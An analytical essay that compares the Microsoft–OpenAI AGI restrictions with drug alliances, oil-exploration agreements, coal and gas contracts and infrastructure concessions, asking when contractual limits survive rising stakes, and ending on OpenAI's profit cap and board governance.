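Researchers could test the capability trigger directly by giving 20 independent panels the same model, test results and OpenAI charter definition, and asking each whether the model was AGI. If 18 panels gave the same answer, the definition would be much more usable than it looks. If they split 11 to 9, it would be useless as a trigger. Telling half the panels that one company had hired them, and the other half that its opponent had, would measure how far experts favour their clients.

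For compute thresholds, auditors could compare the compute that developers report with the records of the data centres that did the training. Researchers could also check each year whether models above the threshold still scored higher on tests of dangerous capabilities than models below it. If the gap closed, the threshold would no longer be a useful sign of danger.

Microsoft and OpenAI could provide evidence by publishing the threshold numbers and the panel's instructions. The panel will probably never produce any, because the April 2026 amendment appears to have abolished it before OpenAI declared AGI.

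Parties may drop a limit even if its trigger is perfectly provable. In 2025, for example, the parties to one contract dropped a ban that had a fixed end date. To test whether provability helps, researchers would need a large sample of contracts that restrict a valuable activity, and would compare how often parties dropped limits with provable triggers and limits with vague ones as the stakes rose. The design view would be right that drafting matters if the provable limits survived much longer. If parties dropped both kinds at the same rate, the structural view would explain the results better.

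## Who gains control when a drug alliance becomes valuable

Drug alliances come closest to providing the large sample of contracts that such a comparison would need. Since the 1970s, small biotechnology firms with a promising molecule but little money have signed contracts with large, well-funded companies that want new drugs. US public companies must file their important contracts with the securities regulator, so economists have been able to read hundreds of them. Some of the small firms later became rich, but both sides were still bound by terms they had agreed to when the small firm was poor.

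### How far the comparison goes

In a typical alliance, the pharmaceutical company provides the money and the biotechnology firm does most of the research. They develop the drug together, and the pharmaceutical company sells it. According to Lerner and Malmendier (2005), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, alliances overtook share offerings in the 1990s as biotechnology firms' main source of finance. Of 200 alliances signed between 1980 and 1995, only 14% had produced an approved product by December 1998. Of those that began at the discovery stage, 5% had produced one and only 31% had reached clinical trials.

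The two sides also want different things. Biotechnology researchers are often former academics who want to publish, and they usually have several projects running at once. The company paying for one drug worries that they will spend its money on another. In 1993 Alkermes sued a smaller partner, Cortex, alleging that Cortex's work on a drug for spasms in the brain's blood vessels infringed Alkermes's exclusive right to neurological uses. In 2019 Microsoft was similarly paying for expensive research with an uncertain result, by people who had a mission of their own.

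Drug companies can rely on patents that stop every other firm from making the same molecule, a regulator that decides whether the drug works, and contracts that tie payments to events a court can check. AI companies mostly cannot rely on these things. A companion contract to Amgen's *Product License Agreement* (1985) defined success for an anaemia drug as a statistically significant rise in hematocrit in patients with kidney disease. A hospital laboratory can measure hematocrit, the proportion of the blood made up of red cells, but no comparable test exists for AGI.

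### Who should own an invention

*The Management of Innovation* (Aghion and Tirole, 1994) extends the theory of ownership to research. In its model, a research unit works on an invention for a customer. Nobody can describe the invention in advance, so the two can only agree on who will own it. Ownership should again go to the party whose effort matters more, but a research unit without money may have to give up ownership even when its own effort matters more.

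Suppose a drug will be worth $100 million if the research succeeds. If the laboratory owns the drug, it will sell it to the company afterwards and they will split the value equally. The laboratory therefore works hard, which costs it an extra $5 million, and has a 50% chance of success. If the company owns the drug, it owes the laboratory nothing for succeeding, so the laboratory does the minimum and the chance falls to 30%.

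| Owner of the drug | Chance of success | Company expects | Laboratory expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 50% | $25 million | $20 million | $45 million |
| Company | 30% | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |

The drug is worth $15 million more in total if the laboratory owns it, but the company is $5 million worse off. A laboratory with savings could pay the company $10 million for ownership, and both would gain. If the laboratory has no savings, the company keeps the drug and the $15 million is lost. The laboratory could offer the company a bigger share of future sales instead, but it would then earn less from success and have less reason to work hard.

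This theory implies that richer laboratories will keep more control, that poor ones will sign some contracts that waste value, and that the parties may renegotiate those contracts once the laboratory has money. Kusterer and Schmitz (2017) tested the model in an experiment with 576 participants. As the theory predicts, ownership affected how much people invested and how they divided the revenue. But when participants could communicate, customers were less likely to refuse to give up ownership to a partner without cash.

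### What money buys at signing

In *The Control of Technology Alliances*, Lerner and Merges (1998) looked for this pattern in biotechnology contracts. An earlier version, *The Control of Strategic Alliances* (Merges and Lerner, 1997), gives the sample size as 200 contracts. They listed 25 control rights, such as the right to manufacture the final product, to market it alone or to shelve the project, and counted how many went to the financing company. Firms with more revenue and financial resources gave up fewer of these rights.

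The result held when Lerner and Merges allowed for the year of signing and when they dropped four rights that often appeared alongside others. The evidence on a project's stage was less clear. Firms with early projects gave up more control, although Lerner and Merges had expected these firms to need it most. A correlation between money and control could also arise because firms with better science find it easier to raise money.

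One of the case studies in Lerner and Merges (1998), *Supplemental Materials*, has clearer evidence of motive. In March 1991 ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, had to choose between an alliance and a share offering. Its managers feared that a pharmaceutical company would drag out the talks until ImmuLogic had almost run out of money, and then demand concessions. The company sold shares to the public in May and signed an alliance with Marion Merrell Dow in December, keeping an equal role in planning American marketing.

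Firms can also accept worse financial terms in exchange for control. When Repligen joined Eli Lilly in 1992 to develop a treatment for inflammation after heart attacks, it wanted to keep control of manufacturing. It accepted a royalty of 5% of sales, less than it had originally envisioned. In return, it would supply the drug to Lilly for about 15% of the sales price, which it believed was more than the drug would cost to make. Lilly took control of marketing, which it knew far better than Repligen did.

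Some contracts include rules for what happens as the relationship changes. Robinson and Stuart (2007), in *Financial contracting in biotech strategic alliances*, studied 125 contracts for early-stage research at small firms. In almost all of them, the partner invested in stages. It often took convertible shares, which it could exchange for ordinary ones, and sometimes seats on the board. The contracts tied the partner's rights to the size of its stake, and some terms depended on whether the small firm later sold shares to the public. Microsoft's veto over OpenAI's major decisions likewise depended on the share of the for-profit arm's funding that had come from Microsoft.

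### The right to walk away

A company that pays for research without knowing what product will come of it can't specify the work in a contract. Lerner and Malmendier argue that the contract should instead let the company end the alliance at will and, if it does, take broader rights to the research than it would have had by continuing.

Suppose a laboratory is developing a drug with a company. If the laboratory concentrates on the drug, the drug will be worth $100 million, and the laboratory will make side discoveries worth $10 million to itself. If it pursues its own interests instead, the drug will be worth $40 million and the side discoveries $30 million. The company can see which the laboratory has done but cannot prove it. If the company ends the alliance, it can finish the drug with somebody else but will get only half the drug's value. It can also earn a fifth of the side discoveries'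 value if it has the rights to them.

Under the contract, the company pays the laboratory $15 million if it continues the alliance. If the company ends the alliance, it pays nothing and also takes the side discoveries.

| What the laboratory did | Company's profit if it continues | Company's profit if it ends the alliance | Laboratory's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on the drug | $85 million | $52 million | $25 million |
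| Pursued its own interests | $25 million | $26 million | $0 |

The company will end the alliance only if the laboratory has neglected the drug, so the laboratory concentrates on it. The company's threat to leave is believable because of the rights to the side discoveries. Without those rights, the company would earn only $20 million by leaving a laboratory that had neglected the drug, so it would stay and pay. The company would then have to promise more than $20 million to keep the laboratory working on the drug.

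A company with better alternatives can use this contract more cheaply. If it could keep three-quarters of the drug's value after leaving, a promise of $5 million would be enough.

Lerner and Malmendier tested the idea on 584 biotechnology research agreements. Financing companies were more likely to have both the right to terminate and broad rights to the research when the parties could not name a leading drug candidate. The link was strongest when the research firm was short of money, and when the financing company was a biotechnology firm that could make more use of the discoveries. Doubts about a laboratory's ability might explain the termination rights, but not why the financing company also took broad rights to the research.

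AGI was an extreme case of research without a named product, so a drug company financing it would probably have asked for the right to end the agreement and keep the technology. The 2019 AGI clause did nearly the reverse by letting OpenAI end Microsoft's access. The October 2025 terms, which let Microsoft keep access to the models even after AGI, were much closer to those of a drug alliance.

### When the innovator finds other money

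Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003), in *Do equity financing cycles matter?*, studied the alliances biotechnology firms sign when investor demand for their shares is low. That demand rises and falls for reasons that have little to do with any one firm's research, and when it is low, small firms rely more on alliances with large companies. An earlier version of the study, Lerner and Tsai (2000), covered 200 agreements signed between 1980 and 1995. It found that agreements signed in such periods did significantly worse than others if they gave most of the control to the large partner. The parties were also disproportionately likely to renegotiate these agreements if the market improved.

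This is the best evidence that a change in bargaining power undoes terms agreed under financial pressure. It also supports the adjustment view, because the agreements most likely to change came from a group that had performed badly. Firms that had to sign in bad years may have had weaker projects more often. That could explain some of the poor results, but it would not obviously explain why the market's recovery led to renegotiation.

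Companies often rewrite drug contracts. In *Changing the Deal*, Edwards counted about 3,800 amendments and more than 600 full restatements in American filings between 2005 and 2017, when companies were filing roughly 600 new agreements a year. Edwards concludes that companies amend a deal once every two years on average, but the same figures fit a much lower rate of about one amendment for every two agreements over the whole period.

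Edwards compared the full old and new contracts for 32 restated alliances between companies. The parties had changed the royalty or profit share in 23 and the milestone payments in 19. Only about a quarter had changed the territory or the field of use, meaning the diseases or types of product that the licence covers. Those two terms are the closest equivalents in drug alliances to a limit on AI development. Even partners who rewrote the whole contract usually changed the payment terms and kept the limits on each other's business. The sample is small, and because it includes only restated deals, it cannot show how often limits survive in general.

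More detailed drafting may make contracts more stable. *The Effects of Contract Detail and Prior Ties on Contract Change* surveyed managers and directors at 115 joint ventures in China, in many industries. Partners who had signed more detailed contracts changed them less and were less likely to weaken or remove terms. Partners who had worked together before made more changes, and tended to add or strengthen terms. The survey cannot establish that the detail caused the stability, because partners in a predictable business would find it easier both to write a detailed contract and to leave it unchanged.

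### ALZA and Ciba-Geigy

In January 1978 ALZA, a Californian company that designed new ways of delivering drugs into the body, had little more than $1 million in the bank and was losing $2 million a month. It had nearly used up its credit and could not sell shares to the public. Ciba-Geigy, a Swiss pharmaceutical company, rescued it and took almost complete control, with 80% of the votes, eight of the eleven board seats, and the right to license any current or future ALZA product. Ciba-Geigy could also block any alliance that ALZA proposed with another company, which limited development at a firm that made its living from such alliances.

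Ciba-Geigy could refuse almost anything, but it could not effectively limit ALZA's outside work. Review panels that it dominated approved most of ALZA's requests for outside projects, but so slowly that ALZA's scientists began to bypass them and ask senior Ciba-Geigy officials directly. Some ignored instructions. Ciba-Geigy worried that ALZA's scientists would reveal its technology in journal articles or use it for competitors, and grew reluctant to share it. In November 1981 it agreed to end the alliance and sell its shares back to ALZA.

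Ciba-Geigy's votes and board seats could not make ALZA's scientists cooperate. This weakness of control bought from a desperate partner is more basic than the problem of a technology suddenly becoming valuable, which was not why the alliance collapsed. Ciba-Geigy was also not simply a rich company exploiting a poor one, since it had taken control partly because ALZA's managers had directed their research badly in the 1970s.

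### Amgen and Johnson & Johnson

Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. In the mid-1980s Amgen was a young company that could make it with genetically engineered cells, but drug companies had turned it down "right and left", an analyst told the trade publication BioWorld. In September 1985 Amgen licensed EPO and two other products to Ortho, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, for $4 million at signing and further payments later.

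The contract divided American patients between the two companies. Ortho could sell EPO for every human use except diagnostics and dialysis. Amgen kept dialysis, which filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. The division would last until both companies agreed in writing to end it, or until one ended the licence because the other had committed a serious breach and failed to correct it within 60 days of being told.

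Amgen began selling its brand, Epogen, in June 1989, and EPO quickly became the best-selling biotechnology product. Amgen and Ortho were in court almost at once. Ortho won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the dispute is decided. On Amgen's appeal, Scirica held in *Opinion of the Court* that a judge may issue such an order even when the parties have agreed to arbitrate. A partner who wants to stop a breach therefore does not always have to wait for the arbitrators.

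Ortho's own brand, Procrit, reached the American market only in January 1991. In July an arbitrator ordered Amgen, which had developed the drug, to pay Ortho, its wealthy partner, $164 million for the 19-month delay. According to the Pink Sheet (1991), a pharmaceutical newsletter, that was about a third of everything Amgen had earned from EPO by then.

Amgen later developed a longer-acting version called NESP, which patients could take once a week instead of three times. Epogen sales had reached $1.4 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ruling Gives Amgen Access to New Market*, and investors expected NESP to sell well among Johnson & Johnson's customers. Shrine reported in BioWorld that Johnson & Johnson began arbitration in June 1997, claiming that the 1985 licence covered the new drug. The claim was reasonable because, under the contract, either company's improvements to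 the licensed products became part of the licence.

But the contract also defined EPO by its sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of a protein. In December 1998 three arbitrators ruled that NESP was a different protein and fell outside the licence, as BioCentury's *Amgen wins NESP arbitration* (1998) reported. Amgen's shares rose $12.19 to $100.31 the next trading day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Ruling Propels Amgen Stock*. Like the "510(k)" milestone in the Auris contract, the exact definition protected the company that gained when the technology moved past it.

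The dialysis limit was harder to police, because Epogen and Procrit were the same protein and a doctor could give either to a dialysis patient. Amgen began arbitration in August 1995, accusing Johnson & Johnson of promoting Procrit for dialysis. BioCentury's *Summary judgement denied in EPO dispute* (2000) reported Johnson & Johnson's announcement in March 2000 that an arbitrator had found that Amgen failed to give it proper notice and a chance to correct the alleged breaches. According to Amgen (2002), the arbitrator ruled for Amgen in October 2002 and awarded it $150 million, but refused to end the licence. Amgen also reported that the arbitrator had called Johnson & Johnson's conduct "illegal, egregious, and indefensible".

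The award came seven years after Amgen complained and equalled about a tenth of Epogen's 1998 sales. A company that expected such a penalty might decide that breaking the limit was worthwhile. Yet the limit survived. Amgen still described the same division of the market in an annual report filed in 2002, 17 years after the companies agreed to it, although EPO had gone from a product nobody wanted to one worth billions.

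Neither company seems to have paid to end the division of the market, probably because Amgen's patents kept other makers of EPO out of the United States. With only two sellers, the division was worth more to them jointly as the market grew, so they had more reason to fight over the boundary but no reason to abolish it.

### What carries over to AI

The ban on Microsoft building AGI resembled Johnson & Johnson's exclusion from dialysis, since both kept a rich partner out of a business that the innovator wanted for itself. But OpenAI had no patent to keep other rivals out, so it probably lost much less by giving up the ban than Amgen would have lost by opening the dialysis market. Such a ban would be more likely to last at a company with a real technical lead, but the lead would have to last as long as the ban.

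OpenAI's freedom over computing fits the statistical evidence on biotechnology firms better, because it grew as revenue and new investors arrived. An AI start-up that wants a safety commitment to last would therefore do better to follow ImmuLogic and raise money before it negotiates with a large partner. If it accepts a commitment only because it needs the money, it will probably try to escape it later, and a large partner that wants the commitment should expect this.

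NESP shows the risk of limiting AI by naming a type of model. Amgen needed years of laboratory work to make a protein that fell outside the contract's definition, but an AI developer can change a model's design, or train a new one by a different method, within months. A broader definition would cover more successors, but it could also be less precise, and BioWorld blamed the first dispute between Amgen and Johnson & Johnson on the "imprecise language" of their deal.

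The drug contracts also differ from an AI safety limit because they did not have to keep dangerous products off the market. Amgen and Ortho divided customers between them, while the FDA decided whether either could sell EPO at all.

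## What happened to agreements not to compete in oil and gas

Amgen and Johnson & Johnson kept their division of the EPO market partly because Amgen's patents shut out other sellers. Oil companies have made comparable promises without that protection. Several of them agree to look for oil in a region only through a company they own together, and years later one of them sees a much larger opportunity that it could pursue without the others. Microsoft's promise not to pursue AGI independently was similar. A company in that position can keep its promise, pay its partners to release it, or end the relationship and the promise with it.

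### The Red Line Agreement of 1928

In the 1920s British, French and American companies quarrelled over the oil of Iraq, which the Ottoman Empire had ruled until the First World War. On 31 July 1928 they settled the dispute by agreeing to share one company, soon renamed the Iraq Petroleum Company (IPC). Four groups took 23.75% each: Anglo-Persian, now BP; Royal Dutch-Shell; the Compagnie Française des Pétroles (CFP), which became Total; and an American consortium whose only members by 1934 were Standard Oil of New Jersey (Jersey Standard) and Socony, both now part of ExxonMobil. Calouste Gulbenkian, the Armenian businessman who had set up the company in 1912, held the other 5%.

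Each partner promised not to seek oil in the former Ottoman lands of Asia except through IPC. The area, outlined in red on a map attached to the contract, included Saudi Arabia and most of the Middle East, but not Iran or Kuwait. The promise went back to 1914, and GEO ExPro, a geology magazine, traces it to European companies' wish to keep Standard Oil out of the region. By 1928 Standard Oil of New Jersey had to make the same promise to get in. According to a US Senate subcommittee's history, *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, this was the condition for the first American foothold there. The American companies accepted a limit on their own exploration in return for Iraqi oil, much as Microsoft accepted limits in return for OpenAI's models.

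The partners wanted the promise for different reasons. Anglo-Persian, Shell and the Americans had plenty of oil elsewhere and liked an arrangement that kept Middle Eastern oil in the ground, where it could not lower prices. CFP had almost no other oil and wanted IPC to explore and produce as fast as possible. It also lacked the money and engineers to explore alone, so it gave up little by promising not to.

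The promise did not bind companies that had never signed it. Standard Oil of California (Socal, now Chevron) found oil in Bahrain in 1932 and obtained a concession in eastern Saudi Arabia the next year. Both places were inside the red line, but the partners had no legal means of stopping Socal.

### An early attempt to buy a release

Socal had no sales network in Asia, so it could sell its Bahrain oil there only by cutting prices. In 1934 Jersey Standard, Socony and Shell decided to buy Socal's concessions to prevent this. Under the 1928 agreement they would have had to offer CFP 23.75% of whatever they bought, so they asked CFP to redraw the line to exclude Bahrain and Socal's part of Saudi Arabia. Fitzgerald (1991) recounts in *Compagnie Française des Pétroles and the Defense of the Red Line Regime* that CFP refused, partly because one of the larger companies had offended its managers with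 patronising "horse-trading".

A year later CFP's president, Ernest Mercier, offered to leave Bahrain outside the line and give up CFP's share of the Saudi concession if CFP could pay less for its Iraqi oil and get back surplus cash that IPC was holding. Mercier told his executive committee that the company could not afford its share of Socal's concessions anyway and had no refineries to process the extra oil. One director attacked the deal on nationalist grounds, and the French government delayed approval until Mercier threatened to resign.

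The prime minister consented in October 1935, but the talks with Socal stalled within weeks. In 1936 Socal got the sales network it needed by taking the Texas Company (Texaco) as a partner. The red line did not change, although the partner with the most to lose had already agreed to relax part of it in exchange for payment.

Fitzgerald concludes that Mercier saw the agreement as "an inter-company truce held in place by a momentary balance of market power". On this version of the adjustment view, CFP, as the weaker party, had to relax the rules occasionally so that its partners would not break them.

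### How the war became a reason to leave

After Germany defeated France in 1940, the British official in charge of enemy property took control of CFP's shares in IPC, which was registered in London, and of Gulbenkian's, because he was living in Vichy France. In September 1940 IPC's lawyers advised that under English law the agreement had ended when two of its partners became enemies. Conlin (2018), in *From the Jaws of Defeat*, which draws on the archives of nearly all the partners, found that the companies decided to carry on as if it were still in force, and they did so for six years.

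By 1946 the Saudi concession, now run by Socal and Texaco through the Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco), looked like the richest in the world. Aramco could produce a barrel for 33 cents and sell it at a profit for 90 cents, while the older companies charged $1.30 or more. Jersey Standard expected to need far more Middle Eastern oil for its European customers. It received 9,300 barrels a day from Iraq, compared with 450,000 from its subsidiary in Venezuela. Socal and Texaco needed capital and customers. The companies began negotiating in May and eventually agreed that Jersey Standard would buy 30% of Aramco and Socony 10%, for $102 million in all.

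Under the 1928 promise, the two buyers would have had to offer their IPC partners just over three-quarters of that 40%, which would have left the two with 9.5% of Aramco between them. Socal estimated that Aramco would be worth $2.2 billion with Jersey Standard as a partner. At that valuation, the partners' 30.5% would have been worth about $670 million, and they would have paid about $78 million for it. Keeping the promise would therefore have cost the two buyers nearly $600 million.

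In September 1946 Jersey Standard and Socony told their partners that the war had voided the 1928 agreement, and that continuing to honour it might expose them to prosecution under the Sherman Act. Conlin takes this fear seriously, since an antitrust case had broken up the old Standard Oil in 1911. But he also shows that American diplomats knew it could serve as an excuse, and somebody at CFP wrote "prétextes!" beside the argument in a report. The French had another reason for doubt a few months later, when the two companies signed long-term supply contracts with Anglo-Iranian (Anglo-Persian's new name) that restricted where they could sell the oil.

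In September Anglo-Iranian had told the other partners that it considered the agreement valid, but in November, after taking legal advice, it changed its mind. On 20 December it signed the supply contracts, under which Jersey Standard and Socony would buy 133 million tons of its oil over 20 years, more than a quarter of its production. Six days later Jersey Standard announced the Aramco purchase. Shell's lawyers also advised that the agreement had ended, which left CFP and Gulbenkian as the only partners defending it.

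The French government protested to Washington and London. *Arabian Oil Concession* (1947), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, quotes a French spokesman complaining that the supply deal had compensated the British for a breach that also injured the French. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that his department had considered the deal's political implications (Hansard, 1947). The State Department replied to the French that the red line had always been a private business arrangement, although American diplomats had followed the negotiations closely in the 1920s.

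### The lawsuit and the settlement of 1948

CFP and Gulbenkian sued their partners and IPC in London in early 1947. The American companies thought they might lose, so they considered a swap in which one of them would take all the American share in IPC and the other would join Aramco, free of the old promise. They also considered a clause under which Aramco would repay them over ten years if the English courts upheld the agreement. In the end they guaranteed a $102 million bank loan to Aramco and put off taking their shares until they had settled the lawsuit, so that no judge could award part of Aramco to CFP.

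A trial would also have embarrassed the partners by revealing how much they earned from Iraqi oil. At the time, Iraq and its neighbours were demanding a larger share, and American senators were investigating the industry. Conlin argues that this threat of publicity kept the other partners negotiating, whatever the plaintiffs' chances of winning.

CFP did not really expect a share of Aramco. It would have needed at least $107 million for one, and France was relying on American aid to pay for its oil. Pierre Guillaumat, the official in charge of French fuel policy, wrote privately in 1947 that France neither needed the Saudi venture nor had the capital for it. One Jersey Standard executive called the French case an attempt "to extort some kind of pay-off".

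The partners signed a new agreement in the early hours of 3 November 1948, eight hours before the court's latest postponement ran out. CFP could take more than its quota of Iraqi oil if it compensated the others, and IPC would build a 30-inch pipeline to the Mediterranean by 1952. The French had already received a million tons a year from a Venezuelan field in 1947 and 1948 through Jersey Standard. Gulbenkian, who had held out longest, got an extra 250,000 tons of oil a year. The ban on separate concessions ended, and neither CFP nor Gulbenkian got any part of Aramco.

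French historians such as André Nouschi have called this a defeat. Conlin considers it a good result, because CFP gave up a right it could not afford to use and got oil it needed. Both can be right, since the buy-out served CFP well but the limit lasted only until the American partners saw a large enough gain in abandoning it. The Iraqi government, which had wanted faster production all along, was not a party to either the old agreement or the new one.

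### BP, Rosneft and TNK-BP

BP owned half of TNK-BP, a Russian oil company, and the other half belonged to AAR, a group representing the billionaires Mikhail Fridman, German Khan, Viktor Vekselberg and Len Blavatnik. Their shareholder agreement gave TNK-BP the exclusive right to pursue new opportunities in Russia on BP's behalf. In January 2011, with its reputation damaged by the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, BP announced an alliance with Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. The two would swap shares worth $7.8 billion and explore the Kara Sea in the Arctic together.

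AAR went to the High Court in London, where BP agreed on 1 February to freeze the share swap and stop discussing the Arctic until arbitrators had considered the dispute (The Moscow Times, 2011). On 24 March the arbitrators barred BP from completing the deal and from negotiating with Rosneft at all, according to *Arbitration Panel Blocks BP-Rosneft Deal* (2011), a notice by AAR's lawyers, Skadden.

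BP then asked to go ahead with only the share swap. The Moscow Times' *BP Fails to Upend Injunction on Rosneft Deal* (2011) reported in April that the arbitrators had refused. The alliance collapsed in May.

AAR (2011) announced in March that the arbitrators had found a breach of the shareholder agreement. But BP said in April that the swap and the Arctic venture still awaited a final decision, and The Moscow Times' *AAR Seeks Final Ruling on BP-Rosneft Deal* (2011) reports that AAR asked in August for a final ruling on the breach. The March order was therefore probably temporary. It was still enough to stop the deal, because Rosneft would not wait indefinitely. The arbitrators issued it about ten weeks after BP announced the deal, whereas the arbitration between ExxonMobil and Hess took 16 months.

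BP and Rosneft also tried to buy out AAR. In May they reportedly offered about $32 billion for its half of TNK-BP, and AAR refused. AAR stood to gain nothing from the Arctic project, so it had little reason to release BP except for money, and it could wait for a better price.

The order stopped BP but did not stop the drilling. On 30 August ExxonMobil and Rosneft announced a $3.2 billion venture. Skadden, the law firm that had helped AAR block BP, was among ExxonMobil's advisers (Karadelis, 2011, *ExxonMobil succeeds BP to Russian Arctic deal*).

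The dispute also soured the partnership. The Independent's *BP's deal with Rosneft on the verge of collapse* quoted AAR's chief executive, Stan Polovets, as saying that BP's "serious misjudgement" had severely damaged relations between the shareholders. In March 2013 Rosneft bought all of TNK-BP for about $55 billion. AAR received roughly $28 billion in cash, while BP received about $12 billion and enough Rosneft shares to own almost a fifth of the company. BP became Rosneft's partner two years after the arbitrators had stopped it from doing so. Its exclusivity promise no longer prevented this because the sale had ended its venture with AAR.

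### Coal contracts when prices fell

Historians are drawn to stories like these because something went wrong. The economist Paul Joskow's 1987 study of contracts between American coal mines and electricity companies is a better guide to what usually happens. He examined 277 contracts in force in 1979, which ran for between one and 50 years. Contracts were longer when the two sides depended more on each other, above all when the power station stood next to the mine. Companies in the position of Hart's power plant evidently preferred a long commitment to repeated bargaining.

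Coal prices fell in the 1980s. Most of the contracts set a starting price and adjusted it for the mine's costs, so contract prices did not fall with the market. An electricity company that took a million tons a year at $40 a ton when it could have bought the same coal for $28 paid an extra $12 million a year. Joskow reported in 1990 that most buyers kept to the contracts anyway. Some renegotiated or went to court.

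These coal contracts had advantages that a development limit lacks. Either side could prove how many tons a mine had delivered and what the price formula required. Regulators generally let electricity companies recover fuel costs from their customers, so a buyer who kept an expensive promise did not bear most of the loss. A buyer who broke the contract could get somewhat cheaper coal, but not a new business. OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of Azure services resembles a coal contract because an accountant can measure the purchases. The ban on Microsoft's AGI work is different because Microsoft could not have charged its customers for the market it was missing.

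### Gas contracts that nobody could afford to keep

American gas pipelines made similar long-term promises and mostly paid to get out of them. After the shortages of the 1970s, they competed for supplies by signing take-or-pay contracts, under which a pipeline pays for a minimum quantity of gas whether or not it takes delivery. If a pipeline promises to pay for 80 units a day at $5 each and its customers want only 50, it owes $150 a day for gas it has not taken. It can usually collect that gas later, but that helps little if demand stays low.

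Demand did fall in the early 1980s, and regulation changed too. In 1984 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released local gas distributors from minimum payments for gas they did not take, although the pipelines still owed their own minimum payments to producers. The next year it encouraged pipelines to carry gas that customers had bought directly from producers at lower prices, so the pipelines' own gas had to compete with it.

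Producers sued, and the contracts were clear enough that many had strong cases. But a pipeline that paid in full might go bankrupt, so producers usually accepted a fraction of what they were owed. In 1987 the commission let pipelines pass part of the settlement costs on to their customers. Pipelines paid roughly $10 billion in total and recovered more than half of it this way, so households and factories that had not signed the contracts helped pay to end them. Columbia Gas, one of the largest pipeline companies, failed to buy out its contracts in time. It filed for bankruptcy in 1991 and used the proceedings to reject the most expensive ones.

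The comparison with coal suggests that a fall in price alone does not break a clear contract. Gas and coal buyers both overpaid in the 1980s, but the gas pipelines lost their captive customers at the same time, so they could no longer afford to keep paying.

### Concessions in Latin America

Governments have much the same trouble with their own contracts. In a 2004 book, the World Bank economist J. Luis Guasch studied more than 1,000 contracts that Latin American and Caribbean governments signed between 1985 and 2000 with private companies to run roads, ports, water systems and other infrastructure. He reported that the parties had renegotiated about 30% of them, including about 55% of those in transport and 74% of those in water. The first renegotiation came an average of 2.2 years after signing, though the contracts often ran for decades.

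Two years is too short a time to learn much about a waterworks, which counts against the adjustment view. Companies asked for most of the renegotiations, and the most common results included higher charges for users and delayed investment. Guasch suspected that many had bid low to win the contract, expecting to hold up the government for better terms once it depended on them and could not easily replace them. But some requests were reasonable, because several countries had currency crises that no bidder could have prevented.

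Guasch also found that parties renegotiated 17% of concessions where a regulator already existed when they signed, and 61% where none did. They renegotiated about 17% of concessions whose regulatory rules were part of a statute, and 40% of those whose rules were only in the contract. Countries with regulators probably also had stronger courts and steadier economies, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, the difference is large, and it supports the argument for backing a limit with public power.

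### What each outcome requires

| Outcome | Cases | What made it likely |
|---|---|---|
| The company kept the promise | Most coal contracts; BP's exclusivity in 2011 | Easily proved terms, and either a way to pass on the cost or a holder who would not sell |
| The partners traded it away | The Red Line Agreement; most take-or-pay contracts | A very large gain from release, and a holder who needed something the other side could supply |
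| It ended with the relationship | BP's exclusivity in 2013; Columbia Gas's contracts | A sale of the joint venture, or bankruptcy |

AAR won quickly partly because BP had announced its breach publicly. An oil company needs a government licence to explore the Arctic, so an exclusive partner will usually find out about a competing project. But a software company can hire researchers, buy chips and train models in its own data centres, and its partner may learn of a forbidden project only when the model is finished. To get the protection AAR had, an AI company would need a right to inspect its partner's training records and an arbitrator who can order a halt within weeks.

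AAR also had no use for anything BP could offer except money. OpenAI's position was closer to CFP's in 1948. It wanted Microsoft's consent to a restructuring, more freedom to buy computing elsewhere and continued goodwill, and it could get these by giving up limits on Microsoft. A company that depends on supplies from the company it restrains is likely to settle, even if it has a good case in court.

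The Red Line case also shows how a limit with several signatories can fail. Five groups had made the promise, and in principle each could insist on it. The American companies won over Anglo-Iranian with a supply contract, Shell went along, and only the two weakest partners were left to sue. If several AI laboratories promised one another not to build a certain kind of system, a company that wanted to leave could first offer computing power or a licence to its strongest partner. It could also cite antitrust law, perhaps sincerely, as a respectable reason for leaving, as Jersey Standard did in 1946.

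The exclusivity term that the arbitrators enforced kept only BP out of the Arctic. Rosneft needed a foreign partner and found another within four months after its deal with BP collapsed. The ban on Microsoft's AGI work had the same weakness, because Microsoft's competitors were free to build AGI.

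## Whether boards, trusts and refusals have held inside AI companies

The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each wanted their company to have a guardian that could refuse as firmly as AAR had refused BP and had no commercial reason to give way. On the design view, such a guardian can uphold a limit if the founders choose its powers well. On the structural view, investors, staff or customers will find a way around it once enough money is at stake.

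### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's nonprofit had good reason to defend the cap on investors' returns, because everything above the cap belonged to it, and it had the power to do so, because its board controlled the company. But the company had set the cap so high that defending it would have achieved little. On 14 July 2019, about a week before Microsoft and OpenAI announced their partnership, Amy Hood wrote to Nadella and other colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies. According to GeekWire, she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

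The cap on Microsoft's returns from its 2023 investment also rose by 20% a year, and after ten increases it would have reached about $370 billion.

OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025, before it had limited anybody's return. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to profits above the cap in return for about 26% of the shares and a warrant for more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

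Whether this was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays its owners. Suppose the caps had added up to $300 billion. If OpenAI paid out $200 billion in total, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms and would get $52 billion with its 26% of the shares. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $260 billion instead of $700 billion. The two arrangements are worth the same if the total is about $405 billion. Leaving the warrant aside, the nonprofit gave up the most in the case the cap was written for, in which AGI makes a few investors enormously rich.

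### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board's power over OpenAI's managers was much stronger than the cap. The board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, and it dismissed Sam Altman this way on 17 November 2023. The four directors responsible were Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI's chief scientist), Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

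The directors had struggled to find out what the company was doing. GeekWire reports that Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge.

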